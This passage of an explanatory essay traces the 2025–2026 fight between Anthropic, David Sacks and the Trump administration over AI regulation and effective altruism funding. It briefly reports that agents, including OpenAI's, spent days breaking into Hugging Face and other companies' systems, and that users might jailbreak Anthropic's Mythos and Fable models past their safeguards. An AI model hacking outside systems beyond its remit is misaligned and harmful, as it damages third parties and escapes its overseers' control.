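The approach depends on officials also judging issue by issue, and Kahn doubts that the officials Anthropic dealt with did so. In his account, other technology companies flattered the president, gave money and promoted executives the president's circle liked. Meta put Dana White, a Trump loyalist, on its board, and Mark Zuckerberg gave $1 million to the inauguration fund. Amodei told Fortune in October 2025 that agreeing with everything officials wanted might help the business, but "that's not what the company is about."

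Anthropic hadn't limited itself entirely to policy, however. In March 2025 it withdrew its legal work from the law firms Skadden and Latham & Watkins after they reached settlements with Trump. Amodei reportedly told staff that he wouldn't work with firms that gave in to what he saw as an attack on the rule of law. The decision may be admirable, but it gave any Trump official who heard of it a reason to doubt that Anthropic's disagreements were only about AI.

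### Courting Republicans

On 4 December 2025 Amodei went to Washington to meet administration officials and a group of senators from both parties. Jones (2025) reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* that they discussed AI policy and export controls, and that a company spokesperson called the talks "productive and substantive". Anthropic emphasized the importance of America and its allies winning the AI race. Even on this theme it had a powerful opponent in Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who discussed chip exports with Trump and Republican lawmakers the same week and told reporters that limits on sales hadn't slowed China.

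By late February 2026 the Pentagon was threatening to exclude Anthropic from its supply chain over the company's limits on military use of Claude. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei was still saying he shared many of the administration's goals, while Sacks and others in the government may have been hoping the Pentagon would carry out its threat.

In March, after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, someone leaked an angry message that Amodei had written to employees. He told them that the administration disliked Anthropic because it hadn't donated to Trump or given him "dictator-style praise", because it supported regulation and spoke honestly about job losses, and because it had held to its limits on military use. He later apologised for the tone. Kahn thinks Amodei was probably right about the administration's reasons. But the message was a diplomatic disaster, because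 officials could now compare it with what he had written five months earlier, that he "fully" believed Anthropic and the administration wanted the same thing.

After that fight the company adopted more conventional methods. It engaged Ballard Partners, a Republican-leaning lobbying firm known for helping clients deal with Trump's circle. Kahn also lists several Republicans and former Trump officials whom it had brought in:

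- Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House
- Mary Croghan, who worked in the first Trump administration's Office of Cabinet Affairs
- Anthony Cimino, the head of federal affairs, formerly on the Republican staff of a House committee
- Roy Blunt, a former Republican senator from Missouri, who joined the national security advisory board

Relations improved until June, and Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) credits the White House with leading the improvement. Amazon's chief executive then warned the Treasury secretary that users might be able to "jailbreak" Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, by tricking them into ignoring their safeguards. The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic took both models offline. "Some of us said it was time to give them a chance," one official told Axios, adding that those people were now questioning that view.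 Officials said Anthropic had dismissed the problem. Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved Fable's release, and a source close to the company denied that it had refused to fix anything.

Anthropic then asked Katie Moussouris, a respected cybersecurity expert, to examine the jailbreak research. Her profile picture on X showed her in a hat supporting Democrats, and Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, posted that "These people really just don't get it". The hat has no bearing on the quality of her analysis, and more than 100 independent experts signed a letter calling for an end to the controls. But choosing her was a mistake, because the people Anthropic was trying to persuade cared about her politics. Lobbyists with good Republican connections might have prevented it.

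The talks went better once Amodei stepped back. Anthropic sent technical staff to meet government cybersecurity officials, then handed the negotiations to Tom Brown, a co-founder, and Sarah Heck, its head of policy, who had served on the National Security Council in Trump's first term. The government lifted the last restrictions on 30 June, after the company strengthened Fable's safeguards. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the two sides had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

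Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that argues for AI regulation from the right, told Kahn that Anthropic had probably underestimated the importance of relationships and money in Washington. He also saw a limit to how far Anthropic could compromise, since doing so might alienate the researchers it needs and the customers who had moved to Claude because it refused the Pentagon's terms.

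### The exchange of August 2026

Sacks co-hosts the podcast *All-In*. In August 2026 one of its guests, the investor Gavin Baker, said that "multiple people I trust" had told him Amodei predicted that Anthropic could one day be "the only private company in the world". Baker took the alleged remark as a sign that Anthropic wanted a future in which only it and the government decided who could use very powerful AI. He also blamed Amodei for the public's fear of the technology. Sacks called the alleged remark "hubristic" and repeated the charge of regulatory capture, according to Kahn's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (2026).

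Sasha de Marigny, Anthropic's head of communications, answered, "Complete and utter nonsense." Sacks noted that Amodei himself had not directly addressed the quotation. Amodei came closest to doing so when he wrote that a tendency for AI to concentrate economic power was very different from a future with only one or a few companies.

The evidence for the remark is hearsay from unnamed people, and Baker soon stopped insisting on it. He thanked another poster on X for "setting the record straight", then wrote that the "larger issue" was that serious people in Silicon Valley believed the story because it fitted Amodei's public messaging. That is a reasonable point about Anthropic's reputation, but it isn't evidence about the company's plans, since people who already distrust a company will find most stories about its arrogance believable.

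Amodei, who rarely uses social media, replied on 15 August with two long posts. In the first, Amodei rejected the choice between concentrating AI in a few hands through regulation and distributing it widely. Fair institutions can spread power, he argued, as courts protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does. He then made a stronger claim than he had in October. Anthropic tries "very hard", he wrote, to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He gave several examples:

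- SB 53 and SB 1047, an earlier California bill on which Anthropic had been ambivalent, both exempted companies below a threshold of revenue or training cost.
- The government testing that Anthropic advocates would be stricter for frontier models than for weaker ones.
- Anthropic's preferred version of a proposal called "Pacing the Frontier" would slow only the very best models and leave those catching up alone.

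This fills the gap in his earlier argument about startups because it covers Anthropic's competitors as well as its customers. If he described the proposals accurately, they look little like the barriers to entry in Stigler's theory. Sacks's allies could still object that a challenger would lose its advantage once it caught up.

Amodei also wrote that AI concentrates power for reasons unrelated to regulation, mainly the enormous computing power that the best models need. In his view, open-weight models help only somewhat, because whoever owns the most chips can still do the most with these models. He welcomed the administration's reported plan to test frontier models before release. He also supported a suggestion by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a body like FINRA, through which the American brokerage industry regulates itself under government supervision.

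In the second post, Amodei agreed that the public's negative view of AI was a big problem, but he called it "fundamentally a crisis of trust" that went back decades (quoted in Willison, 2026). He wrote that people suspect companies and governments of "cooking up some new way to screw them over", so an advertisement saying that AI will cure cancer would just seem deceptive to them. "The thing that will work", he wrote, "is actually curing cancer." He thought the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they hadn't yet delivered on their big promises.

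He is probably right that distrust of technology companies came before his warnings. But both can frighten people, and he offered no evidence of how much each contributes. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, adds that Amodei had recently softened his well-known prediction about AI destroying white-collar jobs, as Anthropic and OpenAI prepared to sell shares. The change may reflect new evidence about jobs, though suspicious readers may think the planned share sales influenced it.

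Sacks replied that any regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state motor vehicle offices that Americans associate with waiting in line. He wrote that models would queue for approval and that the United States would fall behind China, which would not adopt the same constraints. In his summary, Amodei thought frontier AI was too powerful to spread widely, while Sacks's side thought it was "too powerful to centralize". Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026) reported that on his podcast the following Friday, he called the proposed standards body a "Trojan horse" and warned that voluntary standards and testing could become compulsory and shut out open models. The comparison with FINRA gives his warning some support, because most American brokerage firms have to join FINRA.

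By then, Sacks was making a different objection, that the rules would hurt America, which Amodei's earlier reply had not addressed. Amodei had argued that his proposals burden the leading AI companies and help their competitors, but some of those competitors are Chinese. American testing rules that slow Anthropic and OpenAI would give Chinese developers time to catch up. Amodei's defense therefore leaves him more open to Sacks's new objection. His answer to that concern in 2025 had been to deny China advanced chips, which depends on the chip controls being effective.

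### The accusers after a year of reassurance

In June 2026, Sacks conceded to Fox Business that Mythos was "at the level of a cyber weapon", but he also said that AI had become "the new climate change", an imagined catastrophe used to justify government intervention (*Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). He seems to have been moved by the model's capabilities rather than by Anthropic's assurances about its motives. In a July statement to Axios, he still warned of controls "fueled by hysteria, fear, and companies seeking regulatory capture" (*Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*). Baker similarly gave up a quotation but kept his general opinion.

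Some officials were more flexible, though reassurance probably had little to do with it. They ended the June controls after Anthropic changed its safeguards, which they could check. The testing plan that Amodei welcomed in August also brought the administration closer to his position, but the government had its own reasons to want tests, since it had just treated one of Anthropic's models as a security threat.

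Trump's attitude is the hardest to judge. He had called the people at Anthropic "leftwing nut jobs" during the Pentagon dispute, and in September 2025 the White House had left Amodei out of a dinner for technology executives. On 27 September 2026, Trump dined alone with Amodei. It was their first one-on-one meeting, according to a Washington Post report quoted in *Trump Dined with the Anthropic CEO* (Goddard, 2026), and it came after Trump had spent weeks dismissing Amodei's calls for a slowdown. *Scoop* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) described the invitation as a sign of thawing relations. There was less sign of a thaw on policy. Hours before the dinner, Trump said of AI, "I'm for, 'Let's go and let's win,'" according to *Let's go and let's win* (Constantin, 2026).

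## The case against effective altruism and the groups it funds

In October 2025 Sacks was mostly attacking Anthropic. Within a month he was blaming a network of donors and nonprofits for the public's distrust of AI, and by September 2026 the Defense Department was attacking effective altruism by name. But other people had complained about the network before Sacks did, and the first to do so wanted more regulation of AI companies.

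### Fellows in Washington

In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an investigation of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, finance. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. In 2022 it had in effect created the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays the salaries of technology specialists while they work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators helping the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, with AI legislation, two of them Republicans, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI, worked for Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat with a plan to license AI developers.

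A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay such salaries, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science also funds fellows in Congress. Tim Stretton of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight objected that fellows shouldn't draft laws on subjects in which their funder has a stake, and Open Philanthropy had ties to both OpenAI and Anthropic. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that it did not send fellows to particular offices or screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. But an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 described suitable candidates as people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said the programme valued ideological diversity.

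Politico also obtained an April 2023 email from Jeff Alstott, a researcher at the think tank RAND. He attached a detailed proposal for licensing AI developers, said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers of both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy for AI research the same month. RAND said that the draft was not final and that the money did not affect its recommendations. The email is the investigation's best evidence of lobbying out of public view, although lobbyists of every kind share drafts privately.

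The investigation's main critics of the network were academics such as Deborah Raji of Berkeley and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown, who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. They feared that talk of extinction would distract Congress from biased software, misinformation and privacy. Their 2023 complaint that the network was crowding out rules on bias is hard to reconcile with Sacks's claim two years later that its allies were sneaking such rules in. But the critics agreed with Sacks that licensing would protect the largest companies.

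### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

When Sacks gave the network this name in November 2025, he relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a technology culture writer who has spent years mapping groups that warn about AI. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported her calculation that a small circle of donors had put more than $1 billion into work on existential risk from AI. They included Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the FTX exchange, who is in prison for fraud. Weiss-Blatt listed hundreds of organisations and concluded that the movement was "top down" and not grassroots.

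Sacks also argued that the money had affected public opinion. He cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% of Americans, and blamed the difference on "propaganda money". The comparison can't support that claim, because Stanford's 2025 AI Index gives the same two figures and reports similarly low ones for Canada (40%) and the Netherlands (36%). Sacks has not alleged that a billion-dollar campaign made people in the Netherlands afraid of AI.

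Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the fears the billionaire donors talk about. If the donors had manufactured public distrust, the public would probably share their fears. Open Philanthropy said that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on the risks and that AI also had enormous potential for good.

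### Where the money goes

The funders publish many of their grants, so the network is easier to trace than the word "shadow" suggests. Their early money in Washington went to a think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records $55 million for CSET in January 2019. *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support*, published by Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, records another $8 million in January 2021. Politico put the new money for that year at $42 million. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, later ran RAND, where he had discretion over the $5.5 million AI grant and another $10 million for biosecurity.

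Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* lists $2,869,940 in January 2022 for the group that became Horizon's first fellows. Tax filings compiled by Granted AI, a grants database, show $11.8 million from Good Ventures to Horizon in 2023. Zwetsloot had not answered when a reporter asked what share of Horizon's money still came from its first funder. That funder provided about 98% of the foundation grant money in those filings.

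Journalism received less money. Good Ventures' *Training for Good — Operating Costs and Tarbell Fellowship* records a grant of $999,000 in September 2023, partly for a one-year programme for young journalists who cover AI. The Tarbell Center, which now runs the programme, pays fellows' salaries while they work in newsrooms. It also takes money from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, and NBC has disclosed this funding beside a fellow's work. Tarbell's director said in the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* that funders have no say over stories and that newsrooms keep full control. That answers the charge that funders dictate coverage but not quite the charge that they influence it, because a newsroom with a free reporter covering AI will probably run more stories about AI.

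Among the campaigning groups, the Center for AI Safety received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy in late 2022 and organised a public letter about the "risk of extinction from AI" in May 2023. Most of the Future of Life Institute's wealth comes from cryptocurrency that Buterin gave it in 2021.

All these sums are small beside the current ones. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the funder reports committing $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of new people in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, and it committed $352 million in August alone. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the movement's online forum, gives rough estimates for the whole field and counts Coefficient's grants slightly differently:

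| Funder | Who is behind it | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna | $400M | $1B |
| Longview Philanthropy | Advises several large donors | $60M | $350M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn | $35M | $30M |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit that also invests | $30M | $100M |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M |
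| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |

On these figures, Coefficient supplied nearly three-quarters of the money in 2025, so Weiss-Blatt is right that the funding is concentrated. Coefficient's share should fall to a little over half in 2026. It also depends less on one couple than it did. Other donors provided more than $200 million of its total giving in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

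Most of the largest recent grants pay for research. Coefficient Giving gave $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). It also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress. Coefficient has a separate team for American AI policy, led by Caleb Watney. It would therefore be wrong to treat the billion dollars as the budget of a campaign to slow AI down. Tallinn comes closer to the accusers' description, since his stated priorities include speed limits on AI development, veto committees and off-switches.

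*The $43 Billion Machine*, a report from the conservative group Bull Moose Project, puts the total much higher, at $5.9 billion already spent by effective altruist donors and people connected to Anthropic, and $37.8 billion pledged. Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the movement, counted just over $1 billion for AI risk in 2025. Adding everything in the table for 2026 would bring the AI money to about half of $5.9 billion, so much of the rest must have gone to other causes. Coefficient also funds global health and farm animal welfare. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a post on a technology blog, called the New York Post's coverage of these figures "deceptive".

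### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI also suspected that someone was secretly behind the safety groups, but it suspected a different person, Elon Musk. Musk was suing to stop OpenAI from restructuring as a more conventional company, and in 2025 OpenAI used the case to subpoena documents from at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it.

One of the groups OpenAI subpoenaed was Encode, a small organization that had campaigned for SB 53 and had filed a brief on Musk's side. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the brief raised fair questions about who was funding Encode. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, replied that Musk was not funding it. He said a sheriff's deputy had brought the subpoena to his home, and that OpenAI also wanted his private communications about SB 53. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, also denied receiving money from Musk. He said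 OpenAI had asked which journalists and congressional offices his group had talked to about the company's restructuring.

The question about Musk had some basis in at least one case, since he had given $10 million in 2015 to the Future of Life Institute, another of the recipients. But a list of a critic's press contacts would show OpenAI much more than whether Musk had paid the critic. Sacks and OpenAI also can't both be right about who controls these groups unless Moskovitz is working with Musk, who agrees with Sacks about Anthropic.

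### The campaign of September 2026

In September 2026 the government took up Sacks's theme. AI agents had recently broken into outside companies' systems. In one case OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Musk and Dario Amodei called for slower development.

"The robots will not be taking over," Trump told Nvidia's Jensen Huang on Monday 14 September, adding, "The whole thing is a hoax." *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that he also compared fears of AI on social media to "Russiagate" and his own impeachments. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Sacks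 again talked of the "Doomer Industrial Complex".

Forlini (2026), *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, includes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth among the movement's critics, quoting his complaint about "sanctimonious rhetoric" used to "strong arm the United States military into submission". Hegseth wrote this in February, during the dispute over military uses of Claude, so he was using effective altruism to attack Anthropic months before the September campaign.

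Conservative and mainstream outlets covered the subject heavily in mid-September 2026. On 15 September, Fox News's *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (Mizell, 2026) reported critics' allegations of a coordinated campaign. Two days later, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) made a similar case in the Washington Examiner, and *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described how officials were casting effective altruists as the enemy.

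The following week, a memo began circulating in the White House, written by a political adviser to Trump who did not work there, according to *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). The adviser claimed that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that its followers put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and possible machine minds over Americans. The adviser named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the network's builders and called their connections "The Anthropic knot". The memo also mentioned abortion, veganism and Bankman-Fried, without tying any of them directly to Amodei.

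The line about shrimp is a hostile description of a real view. Many effective altruists believe suffering matters equally wherever it occurs, and some extend this to animals and to people not yet born. A nationalist can reasonably disagree with them about whom to help, but an American who cares only about Americans would still want to know whether an AI agent can break into an American company.

Trump's use of the word "hoax" is also hard to reconcile with his government's decision in June to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models because users might defeat their safeguards. The word covers both dangerous hacking tools and a robot takeover, though he could believe in the first danger and doubt the second. The September calls for a slowdown also followed actual break-ins. Forlini also attributes the administration's hostility to fear of losing ground to China and fear that a slowdown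 would hurt a stock market full of AI shares.

The campaign continued outside government. On 29 October, the Stanford Review, a conservative student paper, published *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, in which Wang (2026) alleged a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown.

### What a shared funder proves

A donor can pay people to say what it wants, or it can fund people who already say it. Critics usually imply the first, but the grant records are consistent with both. To show that money changed anyone's mind, critics would need evidence such as a funder's instructions or a group that reversed its position after receiving a grant. None of the records or investigations described here contains either.

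Coefficient does shape the field deliberately. It sees helping to create organisations it thinks should exist as part of its job, and its staff encourage grantees to come back with bigger plans. That supports Weiss-Blatt's phrase "top down". The word "premeditated" applies to every political campaign, including the government's own memes.

People in the network also disagree about important policies. In June 2023 Jack Clark, an Anthropic founder, opposed licensing AI developers because it "looks like picking winners". Matheny, who became an Anthropic trustee that September, recommended licensing to Congress. If Open Philanthropy was dictating a position on licensing, the policy that critics of capture feared most, at least one of them did not follow it.

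Shared funding matters most when people judge a claim by how many experts support it. Suppose a senator hears the same warning from an analyst at RAND, an analyst at CSET and her own Horizon fellow. She may think all three reached it independently. If one donor funds all three, and chose them partly because they already worried about AI, their agreement is weaker evidence than she thinks. She can correct for this only if she knows who funds them, which is why David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for full disclosure. His is the most persuasive complaint about the fellowships, and it applies equally to experts funded by technology investors.

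None of this affects whether the warnings are true. Adelstein told Roytburg that the fact that some wealthy people think a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it". Ryan Greenblatt, who helped to investigate the Hugging Face case, is chief scientist at Redwood, which relies largely on Coefficient's money. A reader might therefore check his interpretation with extra care, but Redwood's funding can't change whether the agents broke in.

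In a 2024 survey that Forlini cites, about 70% of effective altruists placed themselves on the left. Respondents were 68.8% male and 75% white, with an average age of 32.4. It's fair to say that the movement leans left, as young, highly educated Americans do in most fields. A conservative may expect its members to overlook conservative concerns, but the survey doesn't show that their AI proposals are left-wing.

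The left doesn't claim the movement either. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), published in the progressive New Republic, argued that Silicon Valley's elite adopted it to justify hoarding wealth and building an oligarchy. When safety groups recruit conservatives, some critics treat this as more evidence of deception. A report quoted in the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* accused the groups of hiring "enough Republicans to claim bipartisanship" while staff and donors remained overwhelmingly Democratic. That may be true of particular groups, and it can be checked against donation records. But if critics treat Democrats as proof of partisanship and Republicans as an attempt to hide it, the groups can't disprove the accusation whomever they hire.

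### Anthropic's ties and its denials

Anthropic's connections to effective altruism are extensive. Moskovitz took part in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, and Bankman-Fried's FTX invested about $500 million the next year. In 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI policy, held one of the four seats on Anthropic's board. Matheny sat on its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its mission. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a former chief executive of Open Philanthropy who was once Dario Amodei's roommate. Scribner adds that Time magazine found deep ties to the movement among the early staff.

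The company's leaders play this down. Daniela Amodei told Wired in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Amanda Askell, a philosopher and early employee who helps write the principles that guide Claude, called effective altruism "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has insisted that he is not a member.

The Amodeis' denials may well be accurate as statements about personal identity. Effective altruism has no membership roll to check them against, and a person can marry or live with an adherent without becoming one. Askell's remark is harder to accept for Anthropic's first years, when the movement supplied much of the company's money and a quarter of its board. It is more plausible for Anthropic in 2026, which has far more staff and took billions from Amazon and Google early on. Still, a reader who knew only the denials would badly underestimate the connection, and conservatives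 who later learned about the board seat or the marriage had some reason to feel misled.

The memo errs in the other direction by calling Amodei one of the effective altruism movement's builders. He has been close to them and has benefited from the movement, but he did not found it. The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill started it in 2009 with Giving What We Can, a pledge to donate at least a tenth of one's income to effective charities. Anthropic was founded twelve years later.

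The financial connection may soon grow. Moskovitz promised in 2023 to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) estimated in September that the next wave of money for the field could reach $40 billion a year and depended on two stock market listings. Anthropic has since gone public. If its shareholders become the main patrons of AI safety, the budgets of nonprofits that ought to scrutinise the company will rise and fall with its share price. That conflict of interest is more serious than anything in the memo, and it should especially worry people who believe the warnings.

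### Warnings from outside the movement

The fear of losing control of machines long predates the donors who now fund work on the problem. In 1951, six decades before effective altruism had a name, the computing pioneer Alan Turing said that people should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage. Geoffrey Hinton, who spent his career developing neural networks and won a Nobel Prize for that work in 2024, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the danger.

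Some of the loudest recent warnings about AI have come from Trump's supporters. When Amodei predicted in May 2025 that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs, Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, said on his podcast, "We have to get ahead of this." The activist Charlie Kirk expected job losses to be a top issue in the 2028 election, according to Axios' *MAGA's AI juggling act* (2025). Later Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and Senator Bernie Sanders endorsed a declaration in favour of "Keeping Humans In Charge". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that such allies don't necessarily share the safety movement's most extreme fears.

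These endorsements are not fully independent. Bannon and Kirk were reacting to Amodei, and effective altruists helped start Humans First. More than 60 Trump loyalists signed that group's letter asking him to vet the most powerful models, though some of his allies suspect the group is a front. But Bannon has no evident loyalty to Moskovitz, and he can judge for himself whether a warning is worth repeating.

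Trump administration officials had strong political reasons to dismiss the dangers of AI, and no donor had paid them to take those dangers seriously. In February 2025 Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, reports that a new frontier model led officials to reconsider about a year later.

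## Views that fit neither side

Many people in the fight over AI support neither Sacks nor Anthropic. Some conservatives want stricter AI rules than the White House does, for reasons that have little to do with effective altruism. Critics on the left distrust Anthropic as much as Sacks does but want far more government involvement. Some of the company's harshest opponents are safety advocates who think it is increasing the danger from AI.

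### Conservatives who want rules

In September 2025, a month before Sacks accused Anthropic, the Republican senator Josh Hawley spoke at the National Conservatism Conference, a gathering of the nationalist right. He argued that Americanism could not coexist with "transhumanism", the ambition to use technology to overcome human limits, which he believed was driving the AI industry. He said AI was enriching a small elite at the expense of working people, and that the government should inspect the most advanced systems. A year later, the Defense Department invoked Americanism against the people asking for such inspections.

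Hawley argues mostly that AI harms children and jobs. Later that month he chaired a Senate hearing at which two parents described how their teenage sons had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. One of the boys had used Character.AI, which Andreessen Horowitz has backed. Hawley later proposed banning AI companions for minors and requiring reports to the government on layoffs caused by AI. He and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal also proposed that the Department of Energy test advanced models before release, including for loss of control.

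Steve Bannon puts more weight on distrust of technology companies. He has complained that a nail salon in Washington faces more rules than the most dangerous technology in history. In October 2025 he signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Such a ban would go much further than California's SB 53, the law Sacks objected to.

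Religious leaders base their views of AI on human dignity. Pope Leo XIV said in May 2025 that he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII defended workers during the industrial revolution, and that AI posed a similar challenge. The same month, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, evangelical leaders with long ties to Trump, wrote to him that they wanted AI that cures diseases, but not autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that nobody can control.

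Some Republicans also argue that states should be free to regulate AI. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, Trump's former press secretary and now governor of Arkansas, organised Republican governors against the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who led the move to strike it, said states must be free to protect their citizens until Congress passes laws to protect children and privacy. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, also opposed blocking state laws because it wanted states to protect children from chatbots. In 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah and a former Google employee, proposed a bill requiring frontier developers to publish plans for safety and for protecting children. The White House opposed it.

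Parental authority, the value of work, the soul and states' rights are old conservative concerns, and each gives these people a reason to restrain AI companies without relying on a progressive premise. Republican voters seem open to the argument. In a June 2026 survey by the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, 64% of Republicans supported a formal government review of the most advanced models before release, according to the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* Hallas (2026) reported in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* that by September, Trump's dismissal of such fears had put him at odds with Congress as well as the industry's leaders.

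Still, the overlap with AI safety is partial. A ban on chatbot companions for children would not stop an AI system from helping someone make a pathogen, and a person could support the ban while thinking talk of extinction is silly. Hawley's testing proposal and Bannon's signature are better evidence that some conservatives share the movement's main fear.

The populist right's support for AI safety laws doesn't extend to Anthropic. Amodei cited Hawley as an ally on chip exports, but in July 2025 Hawley had held a hearing on AI companies' use of pirated books, and two months later Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over such books. Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist who has told national conservatives that AI developers are globalists and secularists, signed a statement against Anthropic in November 2026. So did Joe Allen, who covered transhumanism for Bannon's show.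 Anthropic's support for safety laws is unlikely to win over this part of the right, because it is a San Francisco firm that wants to build something smarter than people.

Other conservatives distrust the inspectors more than the companies. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) objects to proposals to place outside "safety evaluators" inside AI companies. It claims that some of these experts previously worked on countering disinformation, including one who had advocated special censorship measures against Trump. It also attacks METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as Anthropic's favourite evaluator, and complains that METR's chief executive has supported open borders. A tester's opinion of immigration doesn't affect whether the tests are accurate, but conservatives who resent how social media companies moderated their posts have a fair reason to ask who would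 choose the inspectors. Hawley's answer is a government department. That may not satisfy the foundation, which also criticises RAND for receiving federal funding.

### Critics on the left

In *The AI safety vibe shift*, Newton (2026), who writes Platformer, wrote that people can reasonably accuse AI companies that warn about AI of marketing, blame-shifting and regulatory capture. He takes existential risk seriously but understands why the public long dismissed it as fantasy. Many critics on the left share the suspicion of AI companies and conclude from it that the risk should not be taken seriously.

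In March 2023, thousands of people signed a letter asking for a pause in AI development. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that the letter focused on hypothetical minds while companies exploited workers, took data without permission and concentrated power. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that people who promise salvation through AI and people who predict doom both exaggerate what the software can do. A company may not mind predictions of doom, because they draw legislators away from more practical questions, such as whether its product works and who pays when it fails.

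Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says that since its first safety policy, Anthropic has concentrated on future catastrophes and neglected harm from existing systems, including ordinary chatbot errors. When Anthropic loosened that policy in 2026, she said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used as marketing.

This is close to what Sacks and Andreessen say about motives. Andreessen, too, suspected developers of issuing warnings to make themselves look important. But these critics want regulators to enforce rules on discrimination, labour and data now, whereas Sacks would rather leave most harms to lawsuits. He also accuses Anthropic of covertly introducing "woke" rules, which many of its critics on the left would like to introduce openly.

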